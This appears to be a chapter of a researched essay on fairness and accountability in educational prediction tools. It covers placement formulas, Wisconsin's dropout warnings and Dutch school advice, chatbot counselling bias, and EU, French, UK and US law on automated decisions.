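The college could bring group B's figure down to 14% by admitting 57 of its 75 low-scoring students. But it would then turn away all 25 students in group A who had the same chance of passing, and about 34 of the 57 would fail. In 2016 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that this kind of conflict is unavoidable unless the two groups succeed at the same rate or the prediction is perfect. Otherwise, if a score is calibrated for both groups, the people who succeed can't have the same average score in each group while the people who fail do too.

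When a supplier says its software is fair, a college should ask by which measure. The maths formula in the seven-college experiment narrowed racial gaps among students who were equally likely to pass, but it might do less well on another measure of fairness. The right measure depends on what the score is used for. If remedial courses do students little good, wrongly holding someone back is the worse error, and the college could lower the cut point for everyone. With a cut point of 0.40, it would hold nobody back, but half of group B would fail.

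### Dutch girls and their teachers' advice

Human forecasts can be unfair in ways that are hard to see in any one classroom. Bel and Zhu (2025), in *Verschil in schooladvies tussen jongens en meiden*, analysed about 2.5 million recommendations that Dutch primary schools gave between 2010–11 and 2023–24. In 2023–24, the share of girls recommended for havo or above was 3 percentage points lower than the share of boys, or about 2,500 girls.

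Test results don't explain why boys get higher preliminary advice than girls. Boys and girls do almost equally well on the national test, and in most years slightly more girls than boys have reached the level for vwo, the track that leads to university. Bel and Zhu also compared boys and girls with the same levels in arithmetic, language and reading and the same kind of background, school and region. Between a boy and a girl who were otherwise average, the boy would have a 38.5% chance of having the higher preliminary advice, and the girl 33.6%. This gap of 4.9 percentage points is about as large as it was in 2011–12, but in 2017–18 it was only 1.8 points.

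The gap was 8.5 points among pupils in the middle band for arithmetic, but less than one point among the strongest. Teachers may therefore be giving boys the benefit of the doubt when marks alone don't settle the decision. Bel and Zhu cite earlier research in which teachers rated boys as more confident and resilient, and other work in which nearly half of primary schools took parents' wishes into account. They did not test either explanation.

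Girls also do better later than the advice implies. By the third year of secondary school, more girls than boys are in havo or vwo. The Ministerie van OCW's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap* (2026) adds that girls end up above their advice more often than boys, and below it less often. The advice is supposed to say which track will suit a child, so it would be a poor forecast if it regularly missed this difference, even if teachers judged both sexes correctly at 12 and boys fell behind in their teens.

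The government accepts that schools underestimate girls but doesn't know why. In *Vragen van het lid Rooderkerk (D66) aan de Staatssecretaris* (Rooderkerk and Becking, 2025), a written exchange between an MP and the state secretary, Becking says schools may also be overestimating boys. He warns that moving up later doesn't prove a pupil's advice was too low, since some children benefit from a less direct route. He gives more weight to the pattern that, year after year, girls score above their advice more often than boys.

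Becking also says that the compulsory revision of advice has corrected much of the problem, because the number of girls whose advice was raised went from about 8,500 to 21,000. But schools now raise the advice of far more boys as well. In 2023, 33.5% of girls and 30% of boys scored above their advice, and schools raised it for 77.4% of those girls and 75.6% of those boys, or about 26% of all girls and 23% of all boys. In 2024–25, according to Vreeken and colleagues, the share of boys with preliminary advice for havo or above was 3.7 percentage points higher than the share of girls, and the gap was still 3.4 points in the final advice.

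Revision removed less than a tenth of that gap. One reason may be that the rule can't lower the advice given to a boy whose teacher was too generous.

### Wisconsin's early-warning system

From 2012 to 2023, the US state of Wisconsin used an AI system to predict which students would fail to finish high school on time. *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, a page from the state's Department of Public Instruction, explains the scoring. Each student got a score from 0 to 100 for the likelihood of graduating within four years of starting high school. The model used the previous year's attendance, suspensions, changes of school and test results, along with the student's school and demographic details, including race and family income.

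The state set a threshold of 78.5. The system labelled a student high risk if her score was below the threshold even after adding a margin of error, usually about three points. It labelled her low risk if her score was above the threshold even after subtracting the margin, and moderate risk otherwise. About 11% of students got the high-risk label each year. School counsellors mainly used the labels to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first.

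*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the eighth-grade predictions for about 215,000 students with whether they graduated on time. Nearly 97% of the low-risk students did, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk students and just under 70% of the high-risk ones. The system ranked students fairly well, but most of those it labeled high risk still graduated on time.

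The false-alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for white students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023). The article summarises an investigation that drew on the department's own 2021 analysis.

Perdomo and colleagues found a bias that seems to go in the opposite direction. Among students who actually had an 80% chance of graduating, white students had scores of around 35 and non-white students around 60. A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would have reached the white students first, although both groups needed help equally. The scores were also too low for both groups. The department told schools that a score of 60 meant 60% of similar students had graduated, but the true figure was about 80% for non-white students and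 even higher for white students.

Both findings can be true if the false-alarm rate means the share of eventual graduates whom the system flagged. That share is higher in groups with many low scores, such as group B above. In 2019–20, 75% of Black students in Wisconsin graduated on time, compared with over 94% of white students, so the system had many more Black students to flag, including many who would graduate.

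How much a false alarm matters depends on what the school does next. If it offers tutoring, the student may benefit from the mistake. But Christopher Lyons, a Black student who graduated in Kenosha in 2022, told The Markup that such a system makes students of colour feel "like they're separated". Kennise Perry, who thinks her schools probably considered her high risk, said that the people around a student make the difference. She had people who cared about her and gave her a second chance.

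### Why an accurate warning need not help

Perdomo and colleagues tested whether the labels improved graduation by comparing students just on either side of a threshold, who hardly differed except in their label. The high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 5 percentage points over the moderate-risk label, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 12. The moderate-risk label raised it by about 2 points over the low-risk label. Both estimates are compatible with no effect.

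Five points would be a large gain, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. So the warnings may have helped, but almost a decade of data from a whole state wasn't enough to be sure, even for districts that regularly logged on to see them.

A school can use a forecast to see which students are likely to drop out, but not what would keep them enrolled. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no firm rules on how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded how schools responded. If one school offered tutoring and another sent a stern letter home, the state had no way to learn which worked better.

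A forecast may also add little to what people already know. Perdomo and colleagues trained one model on everything in the records and another only on facts about a student's school and district, such as size, spending and average test scores. They then compared the 11% of students each model rated most at risk. In the first model's group, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% in the second's. If help raised a student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, helping either group would produce roughly 360 extra graduates from a year group of about 65,000.

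This argument assumes that help works equally well for both groups, which the study could not test. Targeting by school would also miss struggling students at good schools. But it would suit Wisconsin, where districts are so segregated by income and race that five of more than 500 schools produce 10% of the dropouts. Using a school's past results to decide where to send more counsellors is much easier to defend than using them to decide a student's grade, which was unjust in England.

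*Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues that dropout prediction reproduces injustice however accurate it is, partly because it stigmatises the student. The Wisconsin findings support the worry that attention goes to individual students when the problem is in their schools. They don't support the claim that warnings always do harm, and a randomised trial in 73 Midwestern schools gives some evidence against it. After one year, schools with an early-warning system had fewer chronically absent students and, as *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* reports, fewer failed courses. Suspensions and low grade averages did not change.

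In October 2023, Wisconsin DPI told districts it was pausing the system and a companion system that flagged students who might not be ready for college or a career. It said it wanted to explore tools that better met schools' current needs.

### What changes when a chatbot knows who is asking

Researchers can test a chatbot for bias by asking it the same question many times and changing only the person's sex, name or background. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) tested four leading models this way, using questions about negotiating a job offer. The models recommended lower salary targets to women than to men. They also advised women to put more weight on flexibility, caregiving and well-being, and men to put more weight on pay and promotion. The study covered job candidates rather than students, but a student who asks which career would suit her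 may well get advice with the same slant.

*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (2026), which is closer to school guidance, tested six models on 14 kinds of student in six counselling situations, with nine levels of information about the student. Of the 756 combinations, 111 (14.7%) showed a statistically significant difference. The clearest pattern was that the models linked low-income and working-class students less often with ambitious routes after school and gave markedly more optimistic responses about affluent students.

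The biases sometimes favoured disadvantaged students. When a description was vaguely negative, the models defended immigrant students and those whose parents hadn't been to college more strongly than others. But when given almost no other information, they underrated immigrant students for gifted programmes. This suggests that a student should give a chatbot her marks and courses, and that a school testing a chatbot should include short, vague questions like the ones students often type.

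Nationality can matter too. *Where Should I Study* (2025) asked three small open models to recommend universities to imaginary students who differed in sex, economic class and nationality. The models favoured institutions in the Global North and often followed gender stereotypes. One of them, Gemma 7B, gave 6,900 answers to the basic question but named only 96 universities in 22 countries. The imaginary students came from 39 countries, so it named no universities in at least 17 of them. Larger and newer models may well cover more universities and countries.

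Other audits have found little or no bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management* (2026) describes a preregistered study by Vohra and Ravikiran on hiring, lending and medical triage, in which the applications differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Asking the model to rank applicants instead of rating them affected the results about as much as the names did. Earlier audits had found less favourable advice for names associated with women and racial minorities.

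The conflict may come partly from the method, since a name is a weaker hint than a statement that the user is a working-class girl. It may also come from the task, because fairness in approving loans doesn't guarantee fairness in career advice. A school therefore can't rely on a general claim that a model is biased or unbiased, and would need to test the model on the questions its own students ask.

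Leaving the decision to a person doesn't remove the bias. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which people used an AI assistant while writing about someone and recommending an occupation for them. When the researchers had deliberately made the assistant biased, 71% of the essays recommended an occupation that fitted the stereotype for the person's sex, compared with 39% with a neutral assistant and 45% in the control group. The writers had final control over every essay. Commercial chatbots are unlikely to be as biased as this assistant, but a counsellor who uses one to draft her advice could pick up its bias in the same way.

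### Forecasts that come true because people act on them

A low forecast can produce the result it predicts. A teacher who expects little of a student may offer her easier courses, so she learns less and her later record seems to confirm the forecast. A college that trains its next model on that record includes the mistake in the training data.

Suppose students of a certain kind have a 60% chance of finishing a degree if they start in the college-level course, but only 45% if they start in the remedial one. A college admits students to the college-level course if their predicted chance of finishing is at least 50%. Its first model wrongly predicts 45% for these students, so they go to the remedial course, and 45% of them finish. The next model, trained on those results, also predicts 45%. The model is now perfectly calibrated, and the college will never discover that 60% could have finished.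 A first prediction of 60% would also have come true, because the students would have started in the college-level course.

The strongest evidence that a lower placement can do this comes from the New York trial, where moving students down in English probably made them less likely to complete the college-level course.

The evidence on expectations is older and more mixed. In a 1968 experiment, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers that certain pupils, whom they had picked at random, were about to make rapid progress. Some of the younger pupils they picked then gained more on an intelligence test than their classmates. Later studies have usually found smaller effects. The experiment also raised teachers' expectations rather than lowering them.

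In Wisconsin, the high-risk label was meant to bring students help that would keep them from dropping out as predicted. Its estimated effect on graduation was positive, and the confidence interval makes it unlikely that the label lowered the graduation rate by more than about 2 percentage points. This is evidence against the idea that such labels do great harm, at least to students near the threshold.

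Dutch school advice could plausibly be self-fulfilling, but this is unproven. Bel and Zhu cite Dijks and colleagues (2020), who suggest that this is partly why the advice predicts later tracks well. Bel and Zhu's own figures offer weak evidence for it. Girls' lead over boys in third-year vwo classes grew until 2016–17 and has shrunk considerably since. The pupils who reached the third year in 2016–17 had left primary school in 2014 and were the last for whom the test, rather than the teacher, decided the track. The timing fits, but other things also changed in those years.

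*The student journey and AI* (Kathrani, 2026) describes how this could happen with course recommendations at a university. If software offers fewer demanding modules to students it predicts will struggle, more of them may stay enrolled, but they may also leave less capable than they could have been. This is a possibility Kathrani raises rather than a finding. The last step in the example above, where a new model learns from results that an old one caused, follows from how such models work, but none of these studies traced it through a real school's data.

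### Whether an algorithm's bias is easier to correct

Supporters of algorithms can accept most of this and still argue that an algorithm's bias is at least easier to find and fix than a teacher's. They have a good case. Perdomo and colleagues could measure the errors in Wisconsin's predictions because the state had stored every score. Anyone can test a chatbot by asking it the same question as a girl and then as a boy, but there is no way to find out what advice a teacher would have given a particular girl if she had been a boy.

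Teachers also can't easily see their own bias. In classes with 12 girls each, a gap of 3 percentage points affects about one girl in every three classes. The Dutch gap isn't concentrated in particular schools either, so hardly any teacher could notice it in her own pupils. To reduce it, the government has to change the habits of thousands of people without yet understanding what causes the gap, whereas Wisconsin could have corrected one model.

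But The Markup reported that nearly two years after its own analysis, the Wisconsin department had not told schools about the findings and apparently had not changed the system. The Dutch researchers could measure teachers' bias because they could compare the advice with a national test and later school records. A college that has never had its formula independently checked knows no more about whether the formula is fair than about whether its counsellors are.

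Correcting an algorithm also means choosing between conflicting measures of fairness. Perdomo and colleagues recommend fixing the scores so that white and non-white students at equal risk get equal priority. If Wisconsin had done so and still flagged 11% of students, non-white students would have replaced some of the white students in the high-risk group. More non-white students who were going to graduate anyway would then have been labeled high-risk, and the racial gap in false alarms would have grown. That might still have been the right choice if the label reliably brought help, but the state never established that it did.

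## Who answers for a wrong decision

Suppose a college places students in maths with a formula like Bergman and colleagues' example and a cut point of 0.50. An applicant's school average of 84 gives her a predicted 0.56 chance of passing. In August a temporary clerk copying her average from a paper transcript types 74 instead. The error lowers the prediction to about 0.26, so the software places her in a remedial course, and a counsellor approves the placement along with 200 others. The student pays for a course she doesn't need. Nobody checks the transcript until November, when a teacher asks why she is there.

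Everyone involved contributed to the mistake, and everyone has an excuse. The developer built a form that accepted the wrong number without requiring a second entry, but the college never requested that check. The college gave the counsellor one afternoon to review 200 files, but it can say that a professional approved every placement. The counsellor signed off on the placement, but nothing on her screen looked odd. The student didn't query her placement letter, which didn't include the average the formula had used.

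When a decision is wrong, someone should explain it to the student, correct it, and perhaps compensate her. Someone may also deserve blame. These can all be different people. The college can move her to the right class without working out whose fault the mistake was, and it can refund her fees even if nobody behaved badly. Blame helps her least and takes longest to settle, because it depends on what each person knew and could have done.

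### Responsibility gaps and moral crumple zones

In a 2004 article the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can leave nobody to blame. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour.
2. The makers and operators of a machine that keeps learning can't fully predict or control what it will do.
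3. So when it causes some kinds of harm, neither the makers nor the operators are responsible, and nobody else is either.

Matthias called this the responsibility gap. He thought society was unlikely to give up such machines, and that the usual ways of assigning responsibility couldn't close the gap.

The mistyped average is not an example of it, because the formula worked as its designers intended and several people could have prevented the mistake. Most placement formulas also stay fixed until someone refits them. A better example would be a neural network that had learned to mark down applicants from one school for reasons its developers couldn't trace.

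Even there, the first premise requires too much control. A college may not be able to foresee what a model will predict for a particular student, but it can foresee that the model will be wrong about many students. It can test the model, use it only to raise placements, and let students appeal. A college that does none of this is at fault for taking a careless risk, just as the owner of an unpredictable dog is at fault for letting it off the lead in a playground.

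Matthias could answer that a careful college would have nothing to apologise for, even though the model would still harm some students. The same is true of careful doctors whose treatments fail. A college can still explain the result, change it or pay for the damage when nobody is to blame. In 2021, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divided the problem into four responsibility gaps: sometimes nobody is culpable, nobody can explain a decision to the person it affects, officials escape public scrutiny, or the people who build and use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm. A rule that closes one of these gaps may not close the others.

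Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, described the opposite danger in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In what Elish called a "moral crumple zone", a person takes the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over, which protects the system's reputation. Her cases included the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. In both, she argued, attention fell more on the operators' errors than on the automated systems that had confused them.

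The counsellor in the example could easily end up in this position. If the college concludes after an inquiry that she approved a wrong placement, it may send her on a training course and leave the form unchanged.

Operators are sometimes at fault, however. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors did not charge the company, although federal investigators also criticised its safety practices. In such cases, Elish's idea is most useful for judging how much blame each party deserves, based on how much control each had. A counsellor who clicked past a clear warning would deserve some blame, but much less if she had only 30 seconds per file.

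Kandikatla and Radeljić cite a warning from medicine that patients, as well as clinicians, can become scapegoats for an opaque system. The same could happen to students who make the final decision. A college could answer every complaint by saying that the student chose the course herself. That is fair if she ignored accurate information, but not if the college's own tool gave her the wrong entry requirements.

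### Whether there should be a right to a human decision

Requiring a person to make a decision is one way to ensure that somebody answers for it. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, considered four possible grounds for a general right to have a person decide, and argued against such a right. He was writing about decisions by the state.

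Huq considered four arguments for a general right to a human decision and found them all too weak to support one. The first is accuracy, but where a machine is more accurate, the right would entitle people to worse decisions. The second is that people should be able to take part and hear reasons, but a machine-run process can allow both, and officials often decide from a file without meeting anyone. The third is that a machine treats people as members of a group instead of as individuals, but human judges also generalise from earlier cases. The fourth is harm to people outside the decision. Huq proposed a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead.

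Huq's criticism of the general right is persuasive, but his substitute would not have helped the student with the mistyped average. If about 26% of students who really have an average of 74 and her test score pass, the formula is perfectly calibrated, but its prediction for her is still wrong because her real average isn't 74. She needs a person who can compare the entry with her transcript and change her placement. A right to human review on request would give her that, and it is much narrower than a right to have a person decide every case from the start.

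People who prefer the broader right can reply that she may never ask for a review, because she doesn't know anything is wrong. This is a serious problem, but she would be more likely to learn of the error from a placement letter that lists the data than from a hurried counsellor.

Kathrani argues that after a serious academic setback or a complaint about fairness, a student often needs to feel that somebody has understood her situation and can take responsibility for what happens next. That is a good reason for a person to answer for the decision and discuss it with her, but it doesn't follow that the same person must also calculate her chance of passing.

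### When a score counts as the decision

European law already includes a right similar to the one Huq criticised. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article covers formulas as well as AI systems. But a supplier can say it only calculates scores, and a college can say its staff make the decisions.

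The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about credit. A woman in Germany had failed to get a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA passed on negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it kept the weights secret and said that its clients took the actual decisions.

The CJEU held that the score was itself a decision because the bank drew "strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. The CJEU also saw a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The agency then wouldn't have to explain the score to the woman, and the bank couldn't, because it generally didn't know how the agency had worked it out.

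By the same reasoning, if a college buys a "readiness score" from a company and turns away nearly everyone who scores below 50, the score probably counts as the decision, even if an adviser signs each refusal. The college could more plausibly claim that people decide if its staff departed from a quarter of recommendations, as Dutch schools do when the test result is higher.

SCHUFA was a "controller", meaning it decided for itself why and how to use the data, which limits how far the ruling applies to schools. Many educational suppliers only process data on a school's instructions, and in those cases the school is the controller and has to answer to the student.

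According to the CJEU, Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a student doesn't have to invoke it. It allows exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Consent is a weak basis for placement, since a student who has no other way onto the course can't freely refuse. A public college would usually need a law authorising the decision. Under the regulation's preamble, such a measure "should not concern a child", but a preamble guides how a law is interpreted and isn't binding like an article.

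Optional guidance normally falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR. If a tool suggests ten occupations and the student may ignore them, the suggestions have no legal effect on her and probably no similarly significant effect. That changes if her school uses the same output to decide who may take advanced physics.

### What an explanation has to contain

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a summary by the CJEU's press office, describes a later case in which a mobile operator refused an Austrian woman a contract costing €10 a month. The operator had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the Austrian court, the information the company later gave her suggested her credit was very good, so it could hardly explain the refusal.

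The CJEU held that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her the algorithm isn't enough. Telling her how much different data would have changed the result may be more useful. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much she may see. National law can't automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

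The college could give the student in the example a good explanation in two sentences. It would tell her that it used a school average of 74, and that she would have entered the college-level course with an average of at least 82 and everything else the same. She would see the mistake immediately. A table of weights would be just as truthful, but she might study it for a long time without noticing anything wrong.

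Explanations of this kind are harder to produce for a neural network, because dozens of different changes to a student's record might have changed the result. The supplier should report the changes that the student can check or act on. She can't act on being told that she would have been admitted if she were two years younger, though that information might be very useful to her lawyer in challenging the decision.

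### The AI Act's line between placement and guidance

The EU's AI Act adds duties for the companies that supply AI systems and the institutions that use them. Annex III of the Act lists uses that count as "high-risk", a class that is legal but subject to strict requirements. Its education entries cover AI systems that

- determine access or admission to institutions or programmes, or assign people to them
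- evaluate learning outcomes
- assess what level of education a person will receive or be able to access
- monitor students for prohibited behaviour during tests.

The Act applies only to AI systems, so it covers fewer tools than the GDPR. The Act doesn't cover a scoring rule written entirely by people, like the one for the Dutch test. A simple regression formula fitted to past data is a borderline case.

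The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are the most detailed official attempt so far to distinguish placement from guidance. The table gives some of the Commission's examples, including several from its online list.

| What the system does | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Recommends to educators whether a new student belongs in a beginner, intermediate or advanced class | High-risk |
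| Matches people to apprenticeships for an employment agency, using school records and aptitude tests | High-risk |
| Suggests university programmes to school students from their stated preferences | Not high-risk |
| Suggests next year's courses from a student's own account of her interests and goals, and isn't meant for use by an institution | Not high-risk |
| Drafts questions that an educator can use to assess a student's readiness | Exempt as preparatory |

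Optional career guidance is therefore mostly outside the high-risk class, and so is a student's private conversation with a general chatbot. The classification is less clear when a school runs a guidance tool on its own students' grades and passes the recommendations to their teachers. Such a tool resembles the guidance examples in its purpose, but the placement examples in its data and readers. The school would be safest asking how staff use the recommendations, because a recommendation about a student's level is hard to present as only advice when it goes to the people who set that level.

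The European Commission classes placement tools as high-risk because they could misclassify students, even when teachers or other responsible staff keep the ultimate decision and may override a recommendation. It reasons that human involvement can't change what a system is for, so adding a counsellor doesn't take a tool out of the high-risk class. This helps guard against moral crumple zones, because the supplier can't shed its own duties by writing "a professional must approve every result" into the manual.

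Suppliers can claim a narrow exemption for a system that performs only a preparatory task, such as indexing or translating applications. Under the draft guidelines, general background information for the person deciding may count as preparatory, but a specific recommendation about the case does not. Suppliers also can't avoid the rules by splitting one system into harmless-looking parts, because the parts count together if their joint output materially influences the decision.

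A system whose purpose is on the Annex III list can't be exempted from the high-risk category if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about them, such as their performance or interests. The European Commission interprets profiling broadly enough to include software that assigns pupils to schools by home address and sibling attendance. A model that predicts whether a student will pass maths is a much clearer case. But profiling alone doesn't make a system high-risk, so a tool that profiles a student's interests stays outside the category as long as its only purpose is guidance.

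If a system is classed as high-risk, Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the supplier to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, guard against automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires the institution to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of a decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This right applies even when a person made the decision based on the system's output, so it covers cases that Article 22 of the GDPR may not.

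Students will have to wait for most of this. The high-risk duties for education were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act that July. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the new date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists education among the fields affected. The right to an explanation applies only to high-risk systems, so it is unlikely to be much use before then. The Commission's guidelines are also still a draft and would not be binding even when final, as the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte points out in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*. Until December 2027, a European student with a complaint about placement will mostly have to rely on the GDPR and national law.

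### From a lottery to committees in France

France is the best-known example of a country that stopped allocating university places by algorithm. Until 2017, school leavers applied through a national system called Admission Post-Bac. For oversubscribed courses that weren't allowed to select by merit, it ranked applicants by where they lived, the order of their preferences and their family situation. If there were still too many applicants, it drew lots.

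In 2017, after a complaint, the French data-protection authority, CNIL, gave the higher-education ministry formal notice. French law at the time prohibited basing a decision with legal effects on a person solely on an automated evaluation of that person, and no human was involved in these allocations. CNIL also found that applicants got too little information about how the system worked. It gave the ministry three months to comply.

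The ministry replaced the system with Parcoursup in 2018. A committee for each course examines the applications and ranks the applicants, and the national platform sends out offers based on those rankings. Many committees do their first sorting with their own formulas, often in a spreadsheet. Parliament exempted the committees from the usual duty of French public bodies to disclose the rules of their algorithms, to protect the secrecy of the committees' deliberations. A rejected applicant could ask for the criteria and the teaching-related reasons for her rejection.

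The students' union UNEF wanted to see the formulas, and the dispute reached the Constitutional Council, France's constitutional court. In April 2020 the Council upheld the exemption, partly because the process wasn't fully automated. A committee could use a formula, but it couldn't base its decision on the formula alone. But the Council required every institution to publish the criteria it used after each admissions round and state how far it relied on algorithms.

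Admission Post-Bac used three criteria and a lottery, which many families hated but which treated all applicants to the same course alike. Parcoursup put people back in charge by having thousands of committees make academic judgements, each with its own formula. Applicants now have a committee that answers for the decision, but there is no longer a single national rule for journalists and lawyers to examine. The annual reports restore some of that scrutiny for the public, but they come out after the applicant's round is over.

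France's Constitutional Council has also dealt with something close to Matthias's problem. In 2018 it ruled that a public body may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control and approval. Whatever philosophers conclude about the responsibility gap, a French university can't create one this way and then use it to avoid answering for a decision.

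### Britain and the United States

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its limits on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new rules, which took effect in February 2026. An organisation may now make most significant decisions entirely by automated means if it tells the person about the decision and lets her comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. Stricter limits apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity. The rules apply unless a person had "meaningful" involvement in the decision, so they should still apply when an adviser signs lists without reading them.

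A British college could therefore let a formula place students and offer a review afterwards. This is close to the arrangement that survives Huq's criticism, but its soundness depends on the quality of the review. Optional guidance is usually outside these rules too, because it doesn't produce a significant decision.

The United States has no general federal right to a human decision or to an explanation of an automated one. FERPA, the federal education privacy law, lets college students, and the parents of younger students, inspect school records and ask for corrections, with a hearing if the school refuses. This would help the student with the mistyped average but not one who thinks the cut point is too high, because the law covers errors in the record, not the school's judgement. Civil-rights laws forbid discrimination by race, sex or disability, whether the decision comes from a formula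 or a counsellor.

Some states have gone further, but their rules leave large gaps. California's privacy regulations treat admission to an academic or vocational programme as a significant decision. From January 2027, companies that automate such decisions must give notice and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. The regulations apply to businesses, so they don't cover public colleges, which place most remedial students. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that named education, but legislators postponed it before it took effect and argued over rewriting it, so a college there should check the current text.

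### Who pays

None of these rights gives the student back her lost term. In the EU, she can claim compensation under the GDPR if she proves that a breach of it caused her damage, which doesn't have to be serious. But a wrong placement doesn't necessarily breach the GDPR. The EU's new product-liability rules, which apply to software sold from December 2026, cover injury, damaged property and lost data, but not a wasted semester. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

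Since 1976, when a California court rejected a claim from a graduate who could barely read, American courts have mostly refused to hear claims that a school taught or placed someone badly. Judges doubt that they can define good teaching or determine what would have happened with better teaching.

A school district may be liable when a counsellor gives a student wrong facts. In *Sain v. Cedar Rapids Community School District* (2001), an Iowa high-school basketball player said that his counsellor had assured him that an English course would count towards eligibility for college sport. The school had never submitted the course for approval, and he lost his scholarship. The Iowa Supreme Court allowed his claim about the counsellor's statement to proceed, but not his claim about the missing paperwork. The surviving claim therefore concerned what the counsellor had said, although an office had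 made the original mistake. The defendant was the school district, which had more money than the counsellor and more power to fix its procedures.

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A college whose chatbot invents an entry requirement should expect to be held responsible too, at least where courts follow the same reasoning.

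These cases suggest that an adviser or supplier of optional guidance can reasonably answer for checkable statements about fees, entry requirements and deadlines, and for hiding that a college paid to appear at the top of the list. They shouldn't have to pay if a student is unhappy in nursing, because they can't promise happiness.

### An appeal before the place is gone

A correction in August helps a wrongly placed student far more than compensation the following spring. A college can arrange the correction without waiting for legislators.

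The institution should begin by naming a person as the decision-maker. If it names only "the admissions team", no individual has to answer for a bad decision, and a student who writes in may get a reply from whoever is on duty. The named person needn't be the counsellor who handled the file. If the counsellor has no say over the cut point or the software, a head of department who does is a better choice because she can also fix whatever caused the mistake. Kathrani proposes that an institution isn't ready to use the system widely unless it can explain a pathway in ordinary language, record its reasons for key decisions and show who is accountable.

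The placement letter should state the data used, what would have changed the result, and the deadline and address for an appeal. Students would then catch many errors without any investigation, because they know their own averages.

The college also needs to record the algorithm's recommendation, the final decision, who made it and the reason for any override. These records protect counsellors as well as students, because they can show that a counsellor objected to a placement and was overruled by her manager, or that she had only one afternoon to review 200 files. Under the AI Act, institutions will have to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months. For a placement made in August, that minimum period ends in February, before anyone knows how the student did over the year. A college that wants to learn from its overrides should keep its records until the students have finished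 the course.

Whoever reviews an appeal must be able to change the placement, not just send the file back to the office that made the mistake. The reviewer also shouldn't be the person who approved the placement. External bodies are usually too slow, because the class has started long before they consider the case. In England and Wales, for example, university students can complain to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator, but normally only after they have exhausted the university's own procedures. The Office also doesn't overrule academic judgement.

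A successful appeal also helps only if the college-level course still has a seat. Suppose a college sends 400 students to remedial maths, 40 appeal and ten succeed. If the college fills every seat in August, those ten students can't join the course. Holding back ten seats until a week after the letters go out would cause little disruption, because the college can give any that are left to students on the waiting list. If a case takes longer than a week, the student should start in the college-level course while she waits, because it is easier to move down in the second week than to join a maths class in the sixth.
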